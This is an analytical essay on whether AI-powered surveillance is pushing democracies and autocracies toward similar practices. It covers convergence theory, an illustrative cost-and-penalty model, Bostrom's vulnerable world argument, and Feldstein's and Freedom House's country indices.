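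China was also much poorer than the Soviet Union, with income per head in 1989 at about a quarter of the Soviet level and 8% of the American level. Its farmers and officials had less to lose from change.

Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989, while protesters filled Tiananmen Square. Tooze writes in *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse* that after he went home, "the two countries' paths divided." Within weeks the Chinese government sent in troops. Having shown that it would use force, the government could impose three years of austerity. Gorbachev was unwilling or unable to do the same in Moscow, so he tried to keep living standards up with money the state did not have.

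China is the best test of convergence theory because it had nearly everything that was supposed to bring political freedom: markets, trade with the West, rapid growth, more schooling and a large class of engineers and managers. It remains a closed autocracy, and defenders of the theory can no longer explain this by saying that China is too poor. Guriev calculated in 2017 that China had reached the same income relative to the United States as the Soviet Union had in the late 1980s.

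China's economy resembles what Tinbergen had in mind, with private firms and market prices alongside dominant state companies and state banks. Baydakov and Mau think the Soviet record rules out combining communist rule with an efficient market, but they make an exception for China and Vietnam, "at least for now". The prediction about planning therefore held in China, but the one about freedom failed.

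In the 1990s Russia had contested elections, private property and a lively press. After 2000, under Vladimir Putin, the government took control of the main television channels and kept serious opponents off the ballot, but it did not bring back central planning or ban private business. V-Dem now counts Russia as an electoral autocracy. Neither Russia's industry nor its level of technology explains why it became freer in the 1990s and less free after 2000.

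### Did the theory describe other countries?

John Kenneth Galbraith's son, the economist James Galbraith, concedes that the theory has not done well as "naive prediction". But he argues that a theory can fail to predict and still explain, and offers Marx as an example. In *Convergence Theory and Contemporary Trends* (2020), he says that neither superpower followed the model, while Germany, Japan, Korea and China did. They took a middle path between unregulated markets and rigid planning, and became industrial leaders. He adds that both superpowers suffered for leaving that path. Russia showed that an industrial economy cannot run on radical free-market principles without an effective regulatory state, and the United States lost its social unity after it weakened its unions and welfare state.

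He also finds his father's direct influence in all four countries. When he arrived in China in the early 1990s to advise on economic reform, planning officials already had their own unauthorised translations of his father's books.

This works reasonably well as an account of industrial policy but has problems as a defence of convergence theory. Germany and Japan were already capitalist democracies with an active state when the theory appeared, so they did not arrive at the middle from either side. He also picked the four countries after seeing that they had succeeded. And his list contains three democracies and one closed autocracy. If all four fit the theory, it no longer makes a prediction about political freedom, which was the prediction people cared about most.

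A large literature also argues that even capitalist economies do not converge with one another. The best-known example is *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), edited by the political scientist Peter Hall and the economist David Soskice. In what they call liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, firms raise money on stock markets and hire and fire fairly freely. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, firms rely more on patient lenders, industry associations and long-term employment. The parts of each model support one another. For example, a company whose bank will support it through a bad year can keep its workers, so it is worth training them for years. Borrowing one part of the other model can therefore make things worse, and countries that face the same technology and competitors may respond differently.

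Capitalist countries differ enough that Jovanović Gavrilović, comparing the United States, Japan and Sweden, suggests it would make sense to discuss convergence between types of capitalism. Critics reply that Germany has liberalised considerably since the 1990s, and James Galbraith himself acknowledges some liberalising reforms there. If Germany and the United States have both moved toward freer markets but remain about as far apart as before, they have moved in parallel without converging.

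### Lessons for arguments from technology

Similar techniques produced similar organisations in some areas, but they did not determine who could remove the government. The convergence theorists were most accurate about what states would provide and how firms would be run, and least accurate where their predictions required rulers to give up power.

Chance and ideas also mattered more than the theory allowed. High oil prices helped postpone Soviet reform in the 1970s, and low ones helped force it in the 1980s. Deng's government shot protesters, whereas Gorbachev refused to, at least in Moscow. The former communist countries began with similar planned economies but diverged widely. Zweynert writes in *Russian Economic Ideas since Perestroika* that this reminded many economists that "ideas and ideologies matter". Someone who knew only the technology of 1985 could not have predicted which of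 these governments would still be in power ten years later.

Every modern economy combines markets with state control, so a theory that predicts "some mixture" is right about Sweden, China and the United States all at once. Similarly, the claim that all governments will use "some" surveillance AI is nearly certain to be true, but it is almost no help in judging whether democracies are coming to resemble autocracies.

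The failure of the 1960s claim does not mean the new one must fail. Communist rulers resisted the predicted change because it would have weakened their control, whereas surveillance AI offers governments more control. The Soviet record provides little evidence about whether courts and voters could restrain governments from using it.

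## Arguments that AI favours surveillance everywhere, and the replies

Writers who expect AI to push every government toward surveillance point to several pressures that work in different ways. Some of these arguments have much stronger replies than others.

### The falling cost of watching people

East Germany paid heavily to watch its population. Page (2026) writes in *AI and democracy* that near the end of the regime the secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants for about 16 million people. That is about one watcher for every 60 people. An AI agent could read someone's messages, and perhaps listen to their conversations, for a fraction of a watcher's salary, so a government could in principle assign one to everyone.

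The argument from cost is that software replaces the people who watch cameras and read messages, which makes it cheaper to watch each additional person, so governments watch more people and watch each of them more closely. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, add that enforcement would become stricter. Police now tend to look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a model could analyse every feed all the time and catch small offences that police used to overlook. The paper's example is Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The American road safety regulator ended this with a recall in 2022, but such strictness would seem draconian if applied to people.

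China's budgets do not clearly support the argument. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks it is unclear whether AI has much reduced the cost of "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for public security. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese censorship, says in an interview in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (Truex 2026) that the models that help a state read text also produce far more text for it to read, and that she does not know which effect is larger.

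These doubts concern total spending, but the argument depends only on a fall in the price of watching each person. A government that can watch people more cheaply may well spend more on watching them. The better reply is that surveillance has drawbacks for a government besides the expense.

### A model of cost and penalty

Suppose a government watches a person when

value > monitoring cost + expected penalty

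The value is what the government gains by watching that person, and the penalty is what it expects to lose through lawsuits, scandals and lost votes. For example, a 1% chance of losing 50,000 to a scandal is an expected penalty of 500.

A hypothetical country of a million people has 1,000 serious suspects, 9,000 activists and minor offenders, and 990,000 other people. To the government, watching a serious suspect is worth 5,000, watching an activist or minor offender is worth 800, and watching anyone else is worth 20. The table shows the share of the population that the government watches as the cost of watching each person falls, first with no penalty and then with a penalty of 500 for each person watched.

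| Monitoring cost per person | Share watched, penalty 0 | Share watched, penalty 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |

As the cost falls from 1,000 to 100, both governments come to watch ten times as many people. The one that faces no penalty starts to watch activists and minor offenders once the cost drops below 800, and the other does so below 300. At a cost of 100 they watch exactly the same people, and an observer might conclude that they were on the same path. Once the cost falls below 20, the government that faces no penalty starts to watch everyone. The other stops at 1% however cheap the technology becomes, so cheaper monitoring produces a gap of 99 percentage points.

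The gap would close if the penalty fell below 19, because watching an ordinary person, at a cost of 1, would then be worthwhile. It would also close if the value of watching ordinary people rose above 501, which might happen after a terrorist attack. Page cites a Chinese study in which local unrest raised demand for face recognition. The two could also converge on restraint if an autocracy expected a backlash with a penalty of at least 19 for every ordinary person watched.

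It also matters whether the penalty grows with the number of people watched. Extending surveillance to the 990,000 ordinary people gains the government 19 each, or 18.81 million in total. A single fine for running an illegal database would have to exceed 18.81 million to deter the government. A court award of 500 to each person in the database would easily deter it, because 500 far exceeds the gain of 19 per person.

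The numbers are made up, and a real government is not a single decision-maker with a price for each citizen. But the model helps sort the other arguments. Existing data lower the cost of surveillance, rivalry and dangerous technology raise its value, and removing officials who might refuse lowers the penalty.

### Data that already exist

States and companies collect a lot of data for reasons other than surveillance. A state registers births and records incomes so that it can run schools and collect taxes. The political scientist James C. Scott called this making society "legible" to the state. Commerce also makes society more legible. Bullock and colleagues note that moving from cash to electronic payments made economic activity much easier to see and helped suppress black markets in countries like India.

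Once such records exist, software can combine them at little extra cost. A government then more or less has a surveillance system without having to decide to build one, and it has to keep deciding not to use it. Sania and colleagues expected democratic and authoritarian systems to differ significantly in this respect, but found linked databases in both.

One reply is that governments often fail to act on what they know. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a government fraud-detection system. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. People can also use AI to make themselves harder for governments to track, with complicated financial structures or synthetic identities. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race"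 between governments and people trying to avoid tracking.

Governments can also design systems that reveal less personal information. With some privacy technologies, a housing office could learn that a family earns less than a certain amount without receiving its tax file. But someone has to require the office to use them. A government that faces no penalty for combining files has little reason to pay to keep them separate, so this reply works mainly where strong institutions already constrain the government.

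### Rivalry between states

A government might dislike surveillance and still adopt it for fear of falling behind. On this argument, better data make better AI, so states that collect data freely get better AI, and other states must copy them or lose. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a framework called "Anarchy as Architect", in which the absence of any authority above states limits which institutions can survive.

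There is some evidence for the middle step. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes work by the economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that Chinese face-recognition firms benefit from the large amounts of surveillance data they receive when they develop software for local police. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a much broader claim in 2018, arguing that the desire to concentrate all information in one place had handicapped twentieth-century autocracies, but that machine learning might turn it into a decisive advantage for such regimes.

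Firms need police data to build face recognition for the police, but such data are of little obvious use for designing drugs or writing software, so an advantage in face recognition does not imply an advantage in AI generally. Competition between states also favours whatever helps them win, which may not be domestic surveillance. The Soviet Union policed its citizens more heavily than the United States did, yet it was the one that collapsed after more than four decades of intense rivalry. Rivalry explains why states spy on each other more convincingly than it explains why they would watch their own citizens.

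### Dangerous technology as a reason to watch everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason why even a free society might choose mass surveillance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

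Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

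If people could easily make a bomb from common materials such as glass and batteries, banning the materials would be hopeless. Threats of punishment would not deter people who want destruction whatever the consequences, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. That leaves intercepting them, which requires watching everybody. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends suspicious ones to a human officer. If this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP, and savings on ordinary policing might more than cover it.

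Bostrom thinks a society could drift into pervasive surveillance, because each step makes data easier to collect and proves convenient, or adopt it in a panic after a few cities had been destroyed. Democracies would come under particular pressure in a panic. If a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because of their constitutional right to privacy would endanger everyone else, and other states would have grounds for complaint.

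Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He accepts that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks overall. How strongly the argument supports surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

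Narrower measures might also be enough. Bostrom himself suggests background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. These measures would affect thousands of people rather than billions. But he argues that they protect only against dangers someone has foreseen, and that a government could not build a general surveillance system overnight when an unforeseen danger appeared.

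Another difficulty is that would-be destroyers are rare. In a country of 60 million, one in a million is 60 people. Suppose the software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag 59 plotters and about 60,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocents for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to make a tenth as many false accusations. This is a serious objection to automatic arrest, but a much weaker one to the Panopticon as Bostrom describes it, because a state could have officers check 60,000 alerts.

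### Officials who can refuse

Surveillance has always needed people to carry it out, and some of them refuse. For this reason, the political scientist Maria Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) describes civil servants as a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think and do. But states now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can use the combined records to find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

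Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes further in an essay that Truex quotes. He writes that autocracies need people to carry out orders, that people often have limits on how inhumane they will be, and that "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits." Steven Feldstein made a milder version of the point in 2019. According to a summary on The Living Library, the first advantage he lists of AI for autocrats is that it helps solve the problem of disloyal agents.

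*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from officials to everyone. States have depended on their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which helped make institutions more responsive. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to them.

This pressure is the most worrying one for a democracy because it weakens the restraint on surveillance. Courts and newspapers often learn about illegal surveillance from officials who leak, so a government that silences its officials is also less likely to lose in court.

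Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' independence. That could work where a government expects courts to enforce them, but it would do less against a leader who is already ignoring the courts. Replacing officials with AI also faces practical obstacles. Bullock and colleagues report that the US government's inventory of its own AI uses, begun in 2023, listed over 1,000, mostly tools that produce data, simplify it or support decisions. They found no agents carrying out varied and complex tasks alone. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this is better evidence of how slowly governments adopt technology than of what the technology can do.

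Punishing disloyalty also deprives a ruler of good advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical model of dictatorship, describes a spiral in which repression gives a dictator more to lose, the dictator then values loyalty over competence, and serious mistakes become more likely.

### Why autocrats may see badly

Harari assumes that a government with enough data will know what its people want. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, dispute this. In an autocracy, officials whose careers depend on the figures falsify them, and a model trained on false figures gives false answers. The government acts on these answers, and its actions shape the next round of data. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people there can complain in public and sometimes get them corrected. Autocracies have far fewer ways to notice such errors. The essay concludes that AI can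 "seriously undermine autocratic regimes" by reinforcing their fantasies (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

Farrell (2023) later called the essay's theses "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* and pointed to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model did worse where there had been more censorship, because people who fear punishment avoid writing the posts it needs to be trained on. More data of the same kind barely helped. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

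The problem should be worst in a crisis, when people write things the model wasn't trained on. In late 2022, Chinese protesters against zero-covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. Censorship of a known phrase can still be very effective. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. Law reports that a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it, and the message never arrived.

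Yang also found that adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model significantly. Law adds that such data do not fully make up for the bias, since people inside China use different coded language. Still, Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) concludes that data from democracies help to build tools of repression elsewhere. Language models trained on text from many countries probably have some of this outside knowledge already, so the blind spot may be smaller now than in Yang's test.

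Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that even good data would leave autocrats with a "calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold. If it is too low, the state punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, and if it is too high, the state misses real opponents. They expect governments to swing between the two, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash", and give China's zero-covid policy as an example. Local officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. Lockdowns involved much more than prediction software, so this swing is only loose evidence about AI.

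They also think much of AI surveillance's power comes from people's belief that it sees everything, a "panopticon bluff" that opponents can call. University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* quotes Anastasopoulos's summary that "there's no perfect setting".

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) criticises the theory that repression blinds the ruler. In its formal model, repression hides a dictator's popularity from the opposition as well as from the dictator. Opponents who do not know how many people would join them may stay at home, and the ruler can encourage this by winning carefully managed elections.

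These theories also explain errors about citizens' opinions better than errors about their movements, because it is easier to lie about supporting the government than about having stood in a square while carrying a phone. More importantly, they concern how well surveillance works, not how much of it there is, and an autocracy can watch everyone and still misunderstand what it sees. They are therefore a good reply to Harari's claim that autocracies will outcompete democracies, but a weak reply to the claim that both will watch their citizens more.

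### State and society growing stronger together

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A weak state, which they call an "absent Leviathan", cannot keep order or protect rights. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries stay in the corridor between the two because the state and society keep competing, which strengthens both.

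Bullock and colleagues apply this to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at least as well as skilled professionals on most cognitive tasks. They stress that the corridor is not self-sustaining and that technology can shift the balance. When factories brought workers together, mass protest became easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social security and collective bargaining. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far greater powers of surveillance or by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them.

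The model of cost and penalty makes the first danger more precise. When monitoring cost 1,000 per person, the cost was enough to protect the 9,000 activists and minor offenders without any legal penalty, because the government valued watching each of them at only 800. Once the cost falls to 1, only a penalty of at least 799 will protect them. A democracy that keeps the same laws while surveillance gets cheaper therefore becomes less free.

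Citizens can use AI as well. Page describes a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, searches parliamentary expense claims for suspicious items and publishes what it finds. But Rosie depends on the parliament publishing the claims. Citizens' tools can usually examine only what the state discloses, whereas the state can often compel people to hand over records. AI will therefore probably not strengthen both sides equally without new rules on disclosure.

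The corridor theory's main weakness is that almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to fix this by using language models to score the strength of state and society in each country over time. By these scores, Britain and the United States stay in the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. This largely matches *The Narrow Corridor*, but the models may well have been trained on discussions of the book, so the match is weak confirmation. A better test would measure the strength of state and society separately before the outcome is known.

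### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling cost | Surveillance spreads as prices fall, including in democracies whose laws have not changed | Democracies with strong courts stop expanding it while prices keep falling |
| Existing data | Police and intelligence agencies gain access to tax, health and payment records in both kinds of state | Records stay separate where the law requires it |
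| Rivalry | Domestic surveillance grows fastest in states with powerful rivals, whatever their regime type | Exposure to rivals makes no difference |
| Dangerous technology | Monitoring of the general public jumps after attacks or near misses, and states press others to follow | Governments respond with controls on materials and laboratories instead |
| Officials who can refuse | Leaks and refusals become rarer where governments analyse data on their own staff | Officials keep exposing abuses at the same rate |
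| Poor information | The most repressive states are worst at spotting new kinds of dissent | Their systems predict unrest as well as those of freer states |
| Calibration dilemma | Autocracies swing between tight and loose control | They settle on a stable threshold without a backlash |
| Narrow corridor | Democracies where oversight grows along with the state's powers avoid surveillance-heavy governance, and others drift into it | Countries with growing oversight drift just as fast |

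Several of these theories predict that surveillance will increase in democracies, so an increase would not show which of them is right. Early evidence can also mislead. In the model, the two governments watched the same people at a cost of 100, but only one went on to watch everyone. The most informative cases are democracies where the tools are already cheap and the police own them, because price no longer limits surveillance there.

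## How many governments have surveillance AI

Democracies are about as likely as autocracies to have surveillance AI, according to the best available counts. These counts come mainly from one researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and his method limits what they can prove.

### Seventy-five countries in 2019

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) examined which of 176 countries used face recognition, "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, or "smart policing" software. The platforms collect data from cameras and other sensors around a city and send it to a command centre. The software analyses police records and other data, sometimes to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

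One full-time researcher and some volunteers went through news articles, company documents, academic papers and campaign groups' reports, country by country. They trusted major newspapers more than blogs, and used blogs only where other sources agreed. They listed the 75 countries where they could document at least one of the tools.

| Regime type | Countries examined | On the list | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
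| Liberal democracy | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| Electoral democracy | 61 | 25 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracy | 49 | 20 | 41% |
| Closed autocracy | 27 | 10 | 37% |

(The shares are Feldstein's. The numbers on the list come from counting the countries in his appendix, and only these group sizes fit both.)

Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries will adopt surveillance AI. Liberal democracies had the highest share of adopters, but the groups are small. Adding four more closed autocracies to the list would have raised that group's share to 52%. Feldstein left out eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, because the evidence about them was only circumstantial or anecdotal.

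The regime labels are also debatable. Feldstein averaged three published democracy ratings and chose his own cut-offs, which made India, Singapore, Malaysia, Serbia, the Philippines and Ivory Coast electoral democracies. V-Dem classified all six as electoral autocracies in its data for 2021.

### Money, armies and newspapers

Even if every entry is right, the table does not isolate the effect of democracy, because liberal democracies differ from other countries in ways that also affect whether they buy surveillance AI and whether those purchases become known.

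They are mostly rich. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa were on the list, which Feldstein attributes mainly to a lack of technological infrastructure. All the Gulf monarchies except Kuwait were on it, and all of those are closed autocracies with oil or gas money. So the 37% for closed autocracies probably averages a rich group in which nearly every government has the tools with a poorer group in which few do. A fair comparison would compare rich democracies with rich autocracies, and the gap in the table might then disappear or reverse.

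Feldstein found that military spending predicted the use of surveillance AI better than regime type did. Forty of the 50 biggest military spenders were on his list of users, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries, or 28%. He suggests that governments that spend heavily on security have both the technical capacity to use the latest tools and the threats that make them want to. This is roughly what the argument from rivalry predicts. But he ranked countries by total spending, and a large or rich country can have a big military budget without being especially worried about its neighbours. Fifteen of the 20 liberal democracies on the list were among the top 50 spenders, including Canada, Italy and Switzerland. Separating rivalry from wealth would require comparing military spending as a share of each country's economy.

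Feldstein's list probably misses more systems in closed countries than in open ones, because press freedom affects what researchers can find. The sources that Feldstein ranked as most reliable were outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, which can investigate a police department in Baltimore much more easily than one in Turkmenistan. Democracies can be secretive too. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* quotes an Argentine campaigner who says that governments avoid publishing their surveillance contracts and delay or ignore freedom of information requests. But Argentina does have campaigners who can file those requests.

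Some reports also overstate what governments have. Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied more countries than any other, had reasons to advertise its projects, and officials like to boast. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the country's minister had spoken of a smart city in Phuket that would track tourists with wristbands, but the project turned out to consist of free Wi-Fi.

Wealth and press freedom both make liberal democracies look like heavier adopters than they would if compared with similar countries. The 51% figure is therefore weak evidence that democracies favor surveillance AI more than autocracies do, but much better evidence that democratic government does not prevent adoption.

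### Ninety-seven countries in 2022

Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. It also added social media surveillance, meaning software that automatically monitors large numbers of online posts. The index leaves out automated passport gates and private systems such as cameras in shopping centres.

| Tool | Countries in 2019 | Countries in 2022 |
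| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |
| At least one of these | 75 | 97 |

Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies by V-Dem's classification, which Feldstein used directly this time. The world had about as many autocracies as democracies. If there were 90 of each, 58% of the democracies and 50% of the autocracies had the tools.

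Feldstein found surveillance AI in 44 of 67 "swing states" (66%), compared with 47% of all other countries. He uses the term for weak democracies and hybrid regimes, such as Brazil, Hungary, India and Kenya. He chose the group partly by his own judgement, so the exact figures deserve some caution. He argues that surveillance could speed up democratic decline in these countries, where the penalty for abusing the tools is uncertain.

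Subtracting the 2019 figures from the 2022 ones does not show whether the gap between democracies and autocracies has changed, because Feldstein sorted countries differently in 2022 and counted a new kind of tool. Some of the 22 additional countries may also have had the tools in 2019 without anyone noticing.

Two earlier counts show how much the results depend on the search. In 2018, an annual survey of internet freedom found surveillance AI from Chinese companies in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. He presents this as a rise, and some of it surely was, but 29 governments are unlikely to have bought such systems in about a year. His project, which was devoted to surveillance AI, probably found systems that the general survey had missed.

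### What being on the list means

Feldstein's index records whether a country has surveillance AI, but not how heavily its government uses it. New Zealand and China each count once, although China uses its systems in Xinjiang to pick people for detention. Feldstein deliberately left out intensity of use because so little was known about it that he thought any score would add too much of the researcher's own bias. The index also does not separate lawful surveillance from abuse, because of the same lack of information.

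Some of the listed systems may hardly work. According to Feldstein, one smart city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years because of legal and logistical problems. People he interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate. Even the 2022 update predates ChatGPT.

The indices show that democracies and autocracies have similar surveillance tools. Feldstein says that European democracies may want them to control migration and track terrorists, while Egypt or Kazakhstan wants to suppress dissent, but that "the instruments are remarkably similar". Other measures are meant to show how governments use these tools.

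### The digital repression score

*The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a 2026 Carnegie essay by Joshi and Feldstein, reports that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but also in countries that had scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Joshi and Feldstein say AI is undoubtedly a big factor.

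The scores are based on expert opinion. The Digital Society Project, which works with V-Dem, asks scholars and other specialists on each country to answer standard questions about its internet and politics. Usually at least five people rate each country. A statistical model then combines their answers, adjusting for some raters being harsher than others. The results usually fall between −5 and 5, with 0 close to the average for all countries and years (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Society Survey Codebook*).

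Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, builds the repression score from eight of these questions using factor analysis, a method that looks for a single quantity that could explain why several measures tend to rise and fall together. The eight questions cover:

- blocking websites
- shutting down the internet
- shutting down social media
- censoring social media
- false information spread by the government at home
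- false information spread by political parties at home
- arrests for political content online
- government monitoring of social media

Only the last of these is surveillance, and none of them is about AI. A country's score can rise because its politicians lie more online, even if its police aren't watching anyone new. A government can also switch off a mobile network without AI. AI may well have contributed to the rise, for example by making false posts easier to produce, but we can't tell that from the scores.

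The rise is also small. Mechkova and colleagues warn that estimates can move slightly from one release to the next, because the model relies on simulation and the experts change. Averaging over many countries cancels much of this noise, but not a general drift in how experts answer. The formula has also changed. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein 2022) adjusted five of the questions for how many people in a country used social media, but the description of the later version mentions no such adjustment. Comparing 2021 with 2025 is sound only if both scores come from the same version.

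Joshi also reports that 86 countries were above the mean in 2021 and 91 in 2025. If she used each year's own mean, the number above it could rise even while repression fell everywhere, because the count would depend only on how the scores were spread out.

### Did the gap between regime types narrow?

A global average cannot answer this question directly, but it limits the possible answers. In an appendix, Feldstein lists the 2021 repression scores of the 67 swing states. The 38 democracies among them average about −0.36 and the 29 electoral autocracies about 0.17, a gap of roughly half a point, which is thirteen times the increase in the global mean from 2021 to 2025. The full gap between democracies and autocracies was probably larger, because the list omits the most secure democracies and the closed autocracies.

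To keep things simple, suppose that half of all countries are democracies. The global rise of 0.04 could then have happened in several ways:

| Change in democracies | Change in autocracies | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.08 | 0 | Narrows by 0.08 |
| +0.04 | +0.04 | No change |
| 0 | +0.08 | Widens by 0.08 |

Even in the top row, a half-point gap would have narrowed by only about 15% in four years. For it to have narrowed more, autocracies would have had to become less repressive on average, but Joshi names several of the harshest ones that became more repressive. These calculations give only a rough sense of scale because they use 2021 country scores from the older version of the index. They do suggest that digital repression remained far lower in democracies than in autocracies, whatever the direction of change.

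A proper test would use country scores for both years from the same release and keep each country in its 2021 group, so that reclassified countries such as the United States do not distort the averages.

The rises that Joshi lists in the United States, Argentina and Italy are evidence that established democracies can become more repressive online. Together with the rises in China and Russia, they look more like parallel movement than convergence, but a few examples chosen because they went up cannot settle whether the two kinds of government are converging.

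### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights, also publishes *Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey that scores each country's internet freedom from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). The score is based on 21 questions about access, limits on content and violations of users' rights, including surveillance.

Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) covered 72 countries. Conditions worsened in 27 of them and improved in 17, marking the fifteenth straight year of decline. Half of the 18 countries rated Free lost points. According to a Freedom House press release, Georgia lost 4 points, and Germany and the United States lost 3 each.

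Internet freedom is falling in democracies too, but the steepest declines over the fifteen years were in Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela, which all scored between 17 and 31 in 2025. The United States scored 73. The gap between democracies and autocracies looks like it is widening, but Russia, Turkey and Venezuela were all rated Partly Free until the mid-2010s, so part of the widening comes from countries becoming more autocratic rather than from a growing difference between democracies and stable autocracies.

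The scale also has a floor. China and Myanmar scored 9 in 2025, so their scores cannot fall much further however much more they censor or spy. If democracies keep losing a point or two a year, the gap in scores will eventually shrink even if repression grows fastest in China.

Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports a sixteenth year of decline, with 16 countries down and 8 up. Freedom House, which had already lost its US government funding for the project, assessed only 38 countries this time and paused its coverage of the other 34. The share of countries that declined rose from 38% to 42%, but that change could come entirely from the choice of countries. In 2025, 27 of the 72 countries declined, so a report covering only 38 of them could have found anywhere from 0 to 27 declines, depending on which ones it kept. Freedom House chose the 38 to represent different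 regions, regime types and kinds of internet control, which is sensible for a report about current events but does not make them a random sample of the 72.

Averages and rankings have the same problem. Freedom House ranked Iceland's internet the freest in 2025 and Estonia's the freest in 2026, but readers can't tell from this whether Iceland's internet became less free unless Freedom House scored it in both years.

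A country's score can still be compared with its own earlier score. Georgia scored 70 in 2025, the lowest score that counts as Free, and fell to Partly Free in 2026. The United States stayed at 73. Vesteinsson notes that the restrictions behind its earlier three-point loss had persisted, and describes extensive federal surveillance of online activists responding to immigration agents in Minnesota. An unchanged score can mean that a government is still doing what it was marked down for the year before.

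Comparing the 38 countries' scores in both years, grouped by the regime type each country started with, would be a fair test for a trend, but only among those 38.

### Blackouts are easier to count than cameras

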